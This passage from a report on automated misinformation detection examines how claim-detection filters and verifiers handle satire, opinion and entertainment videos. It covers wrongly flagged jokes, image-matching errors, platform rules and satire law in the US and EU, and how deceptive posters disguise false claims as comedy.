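| Filter, then the one-step system, FakeTT rates | 695 | 1,830 |

A system that is right six times out of seven can produce more than ten wrong flags for every correct one. This calculation assumes that the system wrongly flags songs and sketches as often as real news. Nobody has tested that, because both datasets consist of news videos. The system may make fewer mistakes on a dance video than on a real news report that resembles a fake. It also uses GPT-4o, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the one-step design doesn't remove the problem the filter was meant to solve.

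*From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FakeAgent, a system that examines a video's content first and searches for outside evidence only if its confidence is low. This reduces the number of searches, but if the system confidently misreads a joke as a serious falsehood, or a serious falsehood as harmless, it never searches for the evidence that might have corrected the mistake.

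Detecting relevant posts and judging them in a single step is more practical when the subject is narrow. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, used one prompt to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to decide whether a video was about cancer and whether it contained misinformation. A video counted as possible misinformation only if it "presented, promoted, or endorsed" a specific harmful claim. That wording requires some commitment from the poster, so a video that quotes a false cure to mock it should not count. The model also had to give a short paraphrase of the claim and one to three pieces of visible evidence, which a reviewer can check.

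### Benchmarks that skip the filter

Most tests of verification begin after someone has removed the videos that a filter would have to recognise. Chen, Kong and Cai (2026), in *MiniVer-V*, collected 195 short videos, mostly from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and excluded those whose claims were purely subjective or for which no evidence could reasonably be found. An annotator then watched each video and wrote out its main factual claim, so people had done both the filtering and the claim extraction before any model started.

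Zeng and colleagues likewise kept only videos with verifiable claims for their benchmark, WildFakeBench. About 41 per cent of its 10,107 videos are misinformation, compared with 1 per cent in the invented feed. High accuracy on such a collection is a poor guide to how many videos a system would wrongly flag on TikTok. Testing the whole process would require an unselected sample of a real feed, including songs, pranks and cooking videos.

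MiniVer-V tests whether a verifier can decline to give a verdict, which matters for posts the filter wrongly passes. For 59 of the 195 videos, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Chen and colleagues had a model add pieces of evidence one at a time until it judged them sufficient, and answer "insufficient" if it ran out. The model recognised nearly twice as many of these videos as it did with the same search when it had to give a verdict. Being able to decline should protect lyrics and dialogue better than satire, which the evidence often contradicts.

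The overall scores were low. With Claude Sonnet 4, macro F1 was 0.510 when the model used an average of 4.5 pieces of evidence and 0.518 when it used 27.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.5 but held only partly with the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

### Whether cheaper verification makes the filter unnecessary

Verification needs less computing power than it used to. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses a model with only 4 billion parameters to plan web searches, summarise the results and reach a verdict. Its verdicts were correct for 76.4 per cent of AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, and it beat earlier systems built on much larger models. Chen and colleagues' method also shortens the final step, by using only about 16 per cent of the evidence, but it first has to score every piece for relevance, so the total saving is smaller.

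The filter can still save money when verification becomes cheaper. If it passes 17.5 per cent of videos, as in the invented feed, it saves money whenever filtering a video costs less than 82.5 per cent of the cost of verifying it. A small classifier easily meets that condition even if verification becomes ten times cheaper. But the savings shrink as the price of verification falls, and at some point an operator may prefer to verify every video rather than lose false claims at the filter.

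Research projects have reached that point. Gemini 3 Flash processed all 97,234 videos that Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues labelled, nearly as many as in the invented feed. But at the rate Steel and colleagues measured, TikTok receives that many posts about every half-minute. Luo and colleagues report that their system takes 29.6 seconds to check a batch of 15 videos. At that speed, TikTok would need roughly 6,150 copies of the system running continuously to check everything, each calling GPT-4o and searching the web. With the filter in the example, it would need about 1,080. Luo and colleagues say the delay may hinder practical use, and they leave avoiding unnecessary model calls to future work.

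Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks the shift away from manual fact-checking has already happened. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game as children in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, although that edition wasn't due in North American shops until June 2005. Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising a process like this by mid-2027.

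His account is good evidence of what an agent can find, but it includes no error rate, and he says the results still need human validation. He had also chosen the photographs, so the agent didn't have to find them among thousands of holiday photos. If the run took eight hours, each photograph took about six minutes. The published check of the video-game picture establishes that the scene is fabricated, but it doesn't identify who made it or address whether the person who posted it was trying to fool anyone or sharing fan art.

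Full Fact, a professional fact-checking organisation, says it often contacts people who make claims and asks them to explain or correct themselves. No system described here does that, and contacting the author of every joke on a platform would be impractical.

Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools* argues that language models are reliable for classifying and summarising text but "actively dangerous when deployed as fact-checkers", because they invent fluent answers. It recommends uses such as that of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, which sorts thousands of claims from short videos into five topics. The objection applies less to systems that search for evidence and show their sources than to models that answer from memory. Some kinds of classification are also riskier than sorting by topic, since recognising satire, like checking facts,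 often takes outside knowledge.

The cost of verification therefore matters less than how often the verifier wrongly flags entertainment. In the invented feed, an unfiltered verifier would have to flag no more than about 1.9 per cent of entertainment posts, instead of 20 per cent, to make as few wrong flags as the system with a filter. If it could do that and still catch 90 per cent of false claims, it would find 900 of them instead of 765, and the only benefit of a separate filter would be to save money.

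## How legitimate speech gets suppressed

Even with a filter, a platform can treat legitimate speech as misinformation. Someone may take a joke literally, or check an opinion or a personal story as if it were a general statement of fact. Software may apply a correct verdict on one post to others that use the same picture for a different purpose. In the best-documented cases, the mistakes that outsiders can trace came from people or, probably, from matching software. Claim detection may have contributed too, but platforms seldom publish the scores used to select posts for fact-checking.

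### Jokes taken literally

In March 2018 The Babylon Bee ran the headline "CNN Purchases Industrial-Sized Washing Machine To Spin News Before Publication". Snopes, a fact-checking site that was then a Facebook partner, rated the story false. According to The Western Journal's *With 'Fact-Checkers' On Their Way Out at Facebook*, which relays the Bee's own account, Facebook threatened the Bee with reduced reach and lost advertising income. Facebook then called the rating a mistake and withdrew it. A person made the judgement, so a better claim detector would not have prevented the rating. The Bee's list of 12 such cases gives one side of a long dispute.

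Lead Stories points out that readers learn a story isn't real whether it is labeled "false" or "satire". So Snopes's article may well have helped anyone who believed the Bee's washing machine story, but the Bee didn't deserve the threatened penalty.

Software can also flag jokes for fact-checkers. Meta's *How fact checking works* lists signals its systems use to detect likely misinformation, including comments that express disbelief. An absurd joke may attract similar comments, especially when readers play along.

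Satire can also break rules that have nothing to do with truth. In December 2020 a Facebook user adapted a meme in which a sweating cartoon character, here with a Turkish flag for a face, can't decide between two buttons. The choices were that the Armenian genocide was a lie or that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the post, eventually citing its hate-speech rules. In May 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal because most of its members thought the meme mocked the Turkish government for holding both positions at once. The Board also told Facebook to publish its exception for satire, which the company had left out of its public rules. A fact-checker who went by the words alone would make the same mistake as Facebook, since both buttons contain false statements that the poster was ridiculing.

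### Opinions and personal stories

Meta excludes opinion from fact-checking unless it rests on false information. Its *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* lets fact-checkers decide whether a post is really an opinion or is "masking false information in the guise of opinion". Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024) gives an example of a "partly false" post that argues for a policy change using several key claims, one of which is provably false.

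The exception is sensible, since otherwise anyone could protect a lie by adding "in my view". But it puts well-argued opinions at more risk than bare ones. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims, and a post supports its opinion with six true claims. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

Someone who posts the same opinion without giving any reasons runs no such risk.

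Fact-checkers and authors may also disagree about what an opinion piece claims. In 2020 Facebook put a "missing context" label on the American commentator John Stossel's video about California's forest fires. The label linked to Science Feedback's review of the claim that poor management, not climate change, causes such fires. Stossel said he had never made that claim, and sued. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022. Whether the label was wrong depends on human judgement about what the video claims.

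Software can change the meaning of personal testimony when it rewrites it as a claim to check. "I've had headaches ever since I started these tablets" may become "These tablets cause headaches", and a verifier may then find trials that show no link. The speaker described her own headaches accurately, but the system has refuted a general claim that she only hinted at. A filter that drops all personal experience avoids this, but it would also miss potentially harmful posts, such as one from a woman who says she replaced her blood pressure tablets with celery juice. A less drastic fix is to keep the original sentence beside the rewritten one, so that a reviewer can see what the rewriting added.

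### One verdict copied to many posts

On 15 June 2026 a Russian drone struck the roof of the Dormition Cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery on UNESCO's World Heritage list. Facebook and Instagram then labelled posts about the attack as false. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) gives the example of Nataliia Shknieieva, from Sydney, who shared the news on Facebook. She soon received a notice that Meta's fact-checking partner had rated her post false, and so did other Ukrainians in Australia.

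The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) traced the labels to a fact-check by the news agency AFP of three images, all apparently made or edited with AI. Two seemed to show photographers setting up outside the monastery before the attack, and Russian propaganda channels used them to claim that Ukraine had staged it. The third showed the cathedral in flames. A spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine shared it during the attack, and many Ukrainian outlets republished it. He said he hadn't known it might be AI-generated.

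Meta first restricted posts that contained the third image, including one from the Kyiv Independent, which Instagram flagged on 25 June. The picture was dubious, but the newspaper was using it to illustrate a true report of a real fire. The labels then also appeared on posts with authentic photographs. Meta ranked the labelled posts lower in users' feeds and left them out of recommendations, and some lost advertising income. Meta told the newspaper that a technical error had caused the wrong ratings and that the company had removed them.

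Meta didn't explain the error, but overly broad matching would fit the pattern. Matching software typically turns each image into a string of numbers and looks for posts with similar strings. If the required similarity is too low, the software may group different photographs of the same burning cathedral. A program that compares captions could also group them. Claim detection probably didn't cause the error, because the posts made serious, checkable claims that even a perfect filter would have passed on for fact-checking. AFP's fact-check concerned particular images, so it doesn't explain the labels on authentic photographs.

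In an earlier case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of prohibited images, and software removed the copies it found. A Colombian user had posted the cartoon, which showed police officers beating someone, 16 months before Facebook removed it in January 2022. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, which overturned the removal in September 2022. The successful appeals were evidence that the bank entry was wrong, and Meta could have used them to stop further removals.

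Matching can also cause wrong flags even when it finds only exact copies. Suppose a fact-checker correctly rates a doctored photograph as misleading, and software finds it in 10,000 posts. If 8,000 repeat the false claim, 1,500 debunk it and 500 make fun of it, copying the verdict to all of them wrongly flags 2,000 posts. To avoid this, the system has to check whether each post makes the same claim, as well as whether it contains the same picture.

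### From a reviewer's queue to removal

The harm of a mistake depends on what the platform does next. The table lists Meta's published rules for countries that still have the fact-checking programme.

| Finding | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| Software predicts misinformation | Meta may temporarily show the post lower in the feed until somebody reviews it |
| Rated "missing context" | A label, generally with no loss of reach |
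| Rated "satire" | A link to the fact-checker's article |
| Rated "false", "altered" or "partly false" | A label, reduced reach and a warning to people who try to share it |
| Misinformation adds to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm | Removal |

Waiting for a fact-check does an author no harm if a reviewer soon clears the post, but the reviewer may never get to it. The Oversight Board considered a video of a protest with added audio of people chanting "Duterte", the name of the former Philippine president. Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation, queued it for fact-checkers and temporarily lowered its visibility for users outside the United States. The fact-checkers had so many posts waiting that they never reviewed it. The suspicion was reasonable because someone had manipulated the video. But an innocent post with the same score could also have lost reach,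 and its author would have had no verdict to contest.

Late corrections don't restore a lost audience. A post that would normally get 10,000 views, 80 per cent of them in the first two days, loses 4,000 if a platform halves its reach for those two days. Lifting the restriction on the third day protects only the 2,000 views still to come. For news such as the Lavra attack, the label also marks the event as false, which may do more damage than the lost views.

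### Why filtering first can protect speech

Without a filter, the verifier has to check every song and sketch on the platform, which produced more than eight times as many wrong flags in the invented feed of 100,000 videos. A filter also keeps comedians' jokes from being judged true or false. A post with no serious claim generally loses nothing when the filter drops it, and neither does a post with a true claim, since platforms rarely give accurate posts extra reach. Critics of automated moderation might still prefer to have no filter, since it is one more program that judges what people mean.

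The protection is weakest for political satire, which is more likely than a song to pass the filter because it resembles news. The model in the S-HArM study missed most of the humorous posts from X.

The benefit also depends on how the platform uses the score. A filter that can only exempt posts from checking can't suppress anything by itself. But if the platform also lowers the reach of posts that score highly as "serious claims", a satirist whose joke is misclassified loses part of her audience before anyone has reviewed the post. Platforms should therefore base restrictions on a verdict about the claim and use the filter's score only to decide which posts to check.

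### Whether some groups suffer more mistakes

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from hate-speech detection, a related task. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models learned this from human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

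Claim detectors also learn from human labels, so annotators who miss irony or exaggeration in an unfamiliar dialect could train a filter to classify such posts as factual claims. Any such effect could be quite different in size from any bias in offensive-language detection, though, because a word that sounds offensive to an outsider doesn't necessarily sound like a factual claim.

In Amatya and Setty's tests of claim detection, the fine-tuned model did much worse on average in other languages than in English. This doesn't show that speakers of other languages have more posts wrongly flagged, because the extra errors may have been claims the model missed. The tests also used translated sentences, and jokes and idioms written by native speakers might cause different mistakes.

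Comparisons of how often political groups are flagged are easy to misread, because a system can flag one group more often without having higher error rates for that group. Suppose two groups each publish 1,000 posts, of which 200 are false in the first group and 50 in the second. A system that catches 80 per cent of false posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 200 posts from the first group and about 88 from the second, even though its error rates are the same for both.

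Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) found an example of this difficulty in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. Twitter suspended politically active conservatives more often than liberals after the 2020 US election, but the conservatives had also shared more links to low-quality news sites. This was still true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality. The study examined account suspensions, not claim detection, and it doesn't rule out bias. Measuring bias directly would require checking a random sample of legitimate posts from each group and comparing the share that the system had flagged.

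Matching errors can harm some groups much more than others, even if nobody intends it. One bad match affects everyone who posts about the same event, so much of the harm from the Lavra error fell on Ukrainians. Meta's explanation that this was a technical error is more plausible than some people's suspicion that Facebook was deliberately hiding Russian war crimes, but the people who lost their audience could not check it.

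### Meta's rules on satire

Newslaundry's *Facebook and fake news* (2019) reported that Facebook was preparing in October 2019 to exempt satire and opinion from fact-checking. It objected that creators of damaging fake news had long used "just satire" as an excuse. The May 2024 rating guidelines took a middle course, allowing fact-checkers to rate a post as satire if it used irony, exaggeration or absurdity for criticism but "a reasonable user would not immediately understand" that it was doing so.

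Lead Stories uses almost the opposite wording and gives a satire rating when a reasonable person *can* tell that the story is a joke. The word "immediately" may reconcile the two definitions. A deadpan story that becomes ridiculous in its third paragraph meets both, while a joke that is obvious from the headline hardly needs a rating. But people often share a headline without the rest of the story, so two careful fact-checkers could still rate the same screenshot differently.

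The guidelines also exclude media from the "altered" rating if a label or watermark clearly shows that AI made it. This helps a satirist who is willing to label a fake video. A separate false claim in the same post can still get another rating.

Fact-checkers still apply these ratings outside the United States, but Meta replaced the US programme with Community Notes in 2025. Meta said that a note, unlike a fact-check, would not reduce a post's reach. A mistaken note can still spoil a joke or embarrass its author.

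### The reasonable reader in US law

American courts developed a similar test for parody long before automated fact-checking. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the televangelist Jerry Falwell sued over a mock advertisement in which he described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The page carried a small-print disclaimer at the bottom that the advertisement was not to be taken seriously. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing actual facts, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't win such damages over a publication unless they show that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

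In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper columnist had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath. The Supreme Court refused to exempt everything presented as opinion from defamation law, since "In my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies facts that someone could prove false. It continued to protect statements that no one could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person.

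Together the two cases roughly match the definition of a checkable claim. *Hustler* concerns commitment, or whether a reader would think the author meant the words as fact, and *Milkovich* adds that an opinion can contain verifiable content. Both tests depend on how a reasonable reader would understand the whole publication, so a stranger's misreading of a cropped screenshot wouldn't settle the matter. A court has months to work out that reader's understanding, while a filter has a fraction of a second. These precedents bind courts and governments, but a private platform in the United States can legally demote a joke that the First Amendment would protect from the state.

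### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it parody. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In September Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the same day.

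The first law, AB 2839, let anyone who received a prohibited deepfake sue the people who posted or reposted it. It applied to altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". This standard concerns whether the recording seems genuine, while the similar-sounding *Hustler* test concerns whether the audience would believe the message. A cloned voice can sound exactly like Harris while saying something few listeners would think she had said.

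Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, both in *Kohls v. Bonta*. California argued that the law didn't cover parody because parody doesn't claim to be authentic. Mendez replied that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the state itself had said a voter might believe the Harris video.

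The law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, in text so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but thought California could have passed a narrower law, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote. He also mentioned fact-checking and Community Notes as less restrictive alternatives, so he objected to government penalties rather than to checking claims.

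The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election media. It exempted satire and parody but defined neither. Alliance Defending Freedom wrote the *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026) for opponents of the law, including the video platform Rumble and The Babylon Bee. The brief argues that platforms would remove too much because they could face lawsuits for leaving a post up but no penalty for taking one down. The brief is partisan, but the American Civil Liberties Union had raised the same concern with legislators.

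The incentive is easy to express as a threshold. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the law, L the platform's cost if it keeps an unlawful post and C its cost if it removes a lawful one. Keeping the post has an expected cost of pL and removing it (1 − p)C, so a platform that only minimises its costs removes the post when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the platform removes any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful. If C is zero, it removes any post that might be unlawful. An exemption for satire helps little under such a rule, because the platform can rarely be certain that a court would consider the post satire.

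In August 2025 Mendez also blocked AB 2655, ruling that it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists briefs from both sides in January and March 2026 and no decision as of August. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking a different election deepfake law.

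### The European exemption for evident satire

The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure instead of removal. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the creator need only disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

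A satirist could therefore mention the AI in the credits or the caption, whereas California would have required large text on the video itself. But the lighter duty applies only if the satire is "evidently" satire. Deadpan satire works by looking real for a while, so a regulator might decide that its purpose wasn't evident enough. The article also covers only the disclosure of AI use, so a platform relying on it would still have to work out whether the person who made a video was joking.

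## How deliberate deception passes as entertainment

The leeway that protects satirists can also help people who want to deceive. If a filter treats jokes, music or acted scenes as signs that a post is harmless, somebody can use them to keep a false claim from reaching the fact-checkers. Nobody will find out unless the operator samples the posts that the filter dropped.

### Why a good test score may not last

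People who sincerely share false claims don't usually adapt to the filter. A woman who recommends celery juice from her kitchen won't change how she films because software mistakes her video for a cooking lesson, so the filter will probably keep missing such videos at about the same rate. People who deceive deliberately can make their claims look more like entertainment, and the filter then misses more of them even though it hasn't changed.

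Suppose a filter passes 85 per cent of false claims that people present plainly, but only 20 per cent of those disguised as entertainment. If d is the share of false claims in disguise, the filter passes:

0.85 × (1 − d) + 0.20 × d

The table applies this invented formula to 1,000 false claims and a verifier that catches 90 per cent of whatever reaches it.

| Share in disguise | Share passed by the filter | False claims caught |
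|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 765 |
| 10% | 78.5% | about 710 |
| 50% | 52.5% | about 470 |
| 90% | 26.5% | about 240 |

On a test set from before the change, the filter would still score 85 per cent. Retraining it on recent fact-checks might not help much, because disguised claims rarely reach the fact-checkers and most of the new training examples would be undisguised.

Posters can adapt without knowing how the filter works. Someone who publishes hundreds of videos and repeats the formats that stay up and attract views will drift towards formats the platform fails to catch. Venkatagiri and colleagues add that creators and their audiences often develop theories about moderation together, and warn that the resulting habits can change faster than researchers can study them.

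Fake announcements by the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept appearing even as platforms deleted accounts. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, traced 6,042 videos to an apparent network that grew from 29 TikTok accounts in June 2025 to 73 in October. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) counted at least 45 new claims in the three months after the charity first exposed the format, including a £500 tax on Christmas decorations. Neither investigation establishes that the posters were avoiding a claim detector, and they may just have replaced lost accounts.

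### Comedy formats and overlooked disclaimers

In the summer of 2026, fake monologues by the American comedians Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart circulated on several platforms. Jed Rosenzweig, who edits a site about late-night television, says in WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* that the familiar format gives the fakes "a kind of camouflage". Viewers expect to see Kimmel joking about yesterday's news, and one commenter thanked him "for speaking the truth". The same format could cause a filter trained to recognise late-night comedy to drop these videos before fact-checking, even though each makes at least one false claim outside the jokes, namely that Kimmel or Stewart said the words.

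A disclaimer may protect the poster more than it informs the audience. A TikTok video with over 360,000 views claimed that the German government had fixed petrol at €3 a litre, when the price was about €1.64. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), the account's profile stated, "All videos are satire and do not contain any real statements whatsoever." Some commenters treated the video as a joke, but many took it seriously. People who saw it in a feed would have had to open the profile to see the disclaimer. Using the profile as evidence would have misled an automated filter into classifying the video as entertainment.

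Disclaimers on the video itself can fail too. Some of the Starmer videos carried the words "generated by AI", but Full Fact concluded from the comments and the number of shares that many people believed them. DW found an AI-generated film of US soldiers raising the flag on Iwo Jima, posted by a YouTube channel that promised "educational and entertaining content". The disclaimer was part of a watermark in the bottom right-hand corner.

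An AI label also tells viewers how somebody made a video, not whether it informs or entertains, since people can use AI to illustrate a true report, a joke or a lie. In May 2026 YouTube made its labels for realistic AI content more prominent, moving them on top of the picture in short videos. Labels for animated or obviously unrealistic content stay in the expanded description. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* notes that a label alone doesn't change how the site recommends a video.

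Many fakes have no label. Smith and Maitland sampled 100 videos from the Starmer network and found labels on 22, all added by the creators. The investigative site Indicator identified 24 YouTube channels, with more than 1.7 billion views between them, that mainly post AI-generated courtroom, police or legal videos. Several labelled their videos inconsistently or not at all, and some mixed invented scenes with real footage, so viewers can't treat a whole video as either drama or a record of real events.

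It is often unclear whether such posters want anyone to believe them. Smith and Maitland think the Starmer network was probably after TikTok's payments for popular videos. A creator who only wants views may not care whether people believe a claim about a curfew or laugh at it, and so may lack informative intent in the strict sense. A filter based only on the author's purpose could therefore be correct by its own definition to drop the video, yet miss a false claim that thousands of people believe.

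### Copies that lose the joke

In 2024 a young man pranked his mother by playing her a fictional television alert about an alien invasion, and filmed her reaction. By August 2026 people were sharing the video as evidence of a real emergency broadcast in American cities, according to a Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026).

A dance video can change in the same way. On 16 October 2026, an Instagram account posted an AI-generated video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing, with disclaimers. Twelve days later, an X account posted it with the words "this isn't AI", as another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) reports. A filter that judged only the images would classify both posts as dance videos. The false claim was in the new caption, so a system that applied its decision about the first post to every copy would have excluded the false post from fact-checking.

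Neither case shows that the person who reposted the video meant to deceive anyone, since they may have believed it. The filter should pass the new post on to fact-checkers either way, because a sincere mistake is still a checkable claim.

Tracing a copy to its source can restore the missing context. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a guide to fake videos of British protests, recommends checking the description, hashtags and account profile, then searching for the first frame elsewhere. The search may lead to an account that posts satire or AI art. A person can do this for one suspicious video, but a filter would have to search for the origin of every post it was about to discard.

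### Coded language and implied claims

Political groups sometimes use a phrase that their followers understand as an accusation and outsiders take as harmless. Venkatagiri and colleagues mention this "dog whistling" as one reason researchers may misjudge a video's message. A filter can look for known phrases, as ShortCheck does, but its list becomes outdated when the group changes its phrases. People can also use TikTok's duet feature, which places a new video beside an existing one, to spread someone else's extreme message while distancing themselves from it.

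Some videos imply a false claim without stating it. In *Cross-Platform Multimodal Misinformation*, Micallef, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues studied posts from 2020 that linked to YouTube videos about Covid-19 and 5G phone networks. One example is a video that discusses the installation of 5G masts at the peak of the pandemic but never says that the masts caused the disease. The researchers classed it as implicit misinformation because it pointed towards a claim that fact-checkers had found false.

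Most of the misleading videos in that study stated their claims openly, and only a small minority were implicit. But the claim was often missing from the post that linked to the video. Existing text classifiers had F1 scores below 0.5 on these pairs of posts and videos. Micallef and colleagues' best model, which used both the post and the video's transcript, scored above 0.74. Adding the transcript therefore recovers many claims that seem hidden, but not claims that are never spoken in the video.

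Other implications are too vague to check. After seeing an AI-generated video of a city, one viewer wrote that "Europe in general is doomed", Digital Journal reports. No evidence could refute that conclusion, so a claim detector would be right to drop it. Far-right activists had shared videos of this kind. A platform that wants to limit such videos has to use other rules, as TikTok did when it banned the creator's account under its rules on hateful ideology.

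### What the Deceptive Humor dataset measured

*Deceptive Humor* studies false claims wrapped in jokes. Real examples are hard to collect because a reader needs to know the false claim to notice the allusion. The paper therefore uses humorous comments that GPT-4o wrote from debunked stories on four Indian fact-checking websites. Some comments combine several stories, and others were revised after the model received feedback and a request for a better joke. Language experts then filtered the results.

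The 9,000 comments are in English, Telugu, Hindi, Kannada and Tamil, and some mix English with the Indian languages. One jokes that Covid is the rare Chinese product that lasts. It doesn't state the fabricated claim behind the joke, that China was spreading the virus as a bioweapon.

The models rated each comment's satire as low, moderate or high, and classified its humour as irony, absurdity, social commentary, dark humour or wordplay. The researchers trained most of the models on 7,200 comments with machine-made labels and tested them on 900 labelled by people.

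| Task | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the commonest test label | Estimated match between GPT-4o's labels and people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire level | 42.2% | 36.6% | 57% |
| Humour type | 31.6% | 28.7% | 59% |

The last column is an estimate based on the published kappas of 0.36 and 0.47. It assumes that GPT-4o used each label about as often in the test comments as in the training comments. The estimate suggests that even a model that had learned GPT-4o's labels perfectly would have disagreed with people on about two comments in five, so much of the poor performance may come from the labels. Types of humour also overlap. For example, the best models classified a pun about a gas cylinder with a "track record" as irony, and a reader could defend either label.

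Some models barely learned the task. One, mBART, scored 30.1 per cent for satire level, and its published scores match those of a model that answers "moderate" every time. The only large language models in the test were the versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 with 2 and 3 billion parameters, so their results can't show how well current models would do.

The researchers conclude that models struggle with deceptive humour even though they can handle humour or misinformation alone. Their experiment doesn't test that, because no model had to classify a comment as deceptive or not, or identify the false claim behind it. Every comment came from a fabricated story, so a program that labelled them all deceptive would have been right every time. Measuring the risk to a filter would require adding harmless jokes about the same subjects to the dataset, including jokes that mock people who believe the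 false stories.

Synthetic jokes have other limits. GPT-4o's comments were not written to convince anybody, and they have no poster, audience or replies. The humour also seemed less natural in some languages. English comments scored 8.2 on a scale of 1 to 10 for seeming human and culturally authentic, while Tamil comments scored 5.9. A filter trained on this material might learn GPT-4o's style of joking and miss the jokes people write.

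### Testing a filter against changed wording

In related tasks, accuracy can depend heavily on familiar wording. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested software that detects AI-written text. Detectors trained on ordinary examples did well on ordinary text but much worse on text that another program had paraphrased to mislead them. Adding paraphrased examples to the training data largely solved the problem, and paraphrasing those examples a second time helped little more.

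A filter might benefit from similar training on disguised claims. However, a paraphrasing program changes text in fairly regular ways, while a person can move a claim from the narration to a song or a picture. Training on past disguises may therefore not prepare a filter for new ones.

A test of whether rewording can cause a verifier to make mistakes has to keep the claim the same. If "Waiting times have doubled" is rewritten as "Some waiting times have risen" and the verdict changes from false to true, the new verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since the second claim is weaker and may be true. *AtomEval* (2026) therefore breaks claims into small factual parts and counts an attack as successful only if the rewrite preserves them. On FEVER, a standard collection of claims for verification, the usual measure overstated how often attacks succeeded.

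*When Claims Evolve* (2025) makes a similar check in tests of software that matches posts to existing fact-checks. The edits include typing errors, dialect, changed names and complete rewrites, and a language model judges whether each is valid. To test claim detection the same way, researchers could present one false claim as a plain statement, a joke, a scene and a question, and have people confirm that viewers still take away the same message. The drop in recall from the plain version to each of the others would show how much that form helps a false claim escape detection.

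### Judging harm and reach instead of intent

One remedy is to judge a post by whether people could believe it and be misled in a harmful way, rather than by what its author meant. After a fake video appeared to show City of York Council's deputy leader handing cash to men in balaclavas, the council said the material "isn't satire" and that its makers meant to mislead people, according to Local Government Lawyer's *City of York councillor targeted by AI deepfakes*. The council may well be right, but it isn't neutral, and software couldn't determine the makers' intent from the pictures. It is easier to see that viewers could believe the video and that the belief would harm a real person.

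A platform could rank posts for checking by:

priority = p × v × h

Here p is the probability that viewers will take a false claim from the post, v is the number of further views it is likely to get, and h is the harm per misled viewer. A comic video about medicines with a p of 0.02, 500,000 expected views and a harm score of 5 has a priority of 50,000. A plain false claim about a footballer, with a p of 0.6, 10,000 expected views and a harm score of 1, has a priority of 6,000. Fact-checkers would therefore check the comic video first, although it is probably harmless.

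This only partly fixes the weakness, because a good disguise also lowers the software's estimate of p. If p falls to 0.0001, the priority of the medicines video drops to 250. An operator could set a minimum p for dangerous subjects. With a minimum of 0.01, the video's priority would be at least 25,000, however silly it looked.

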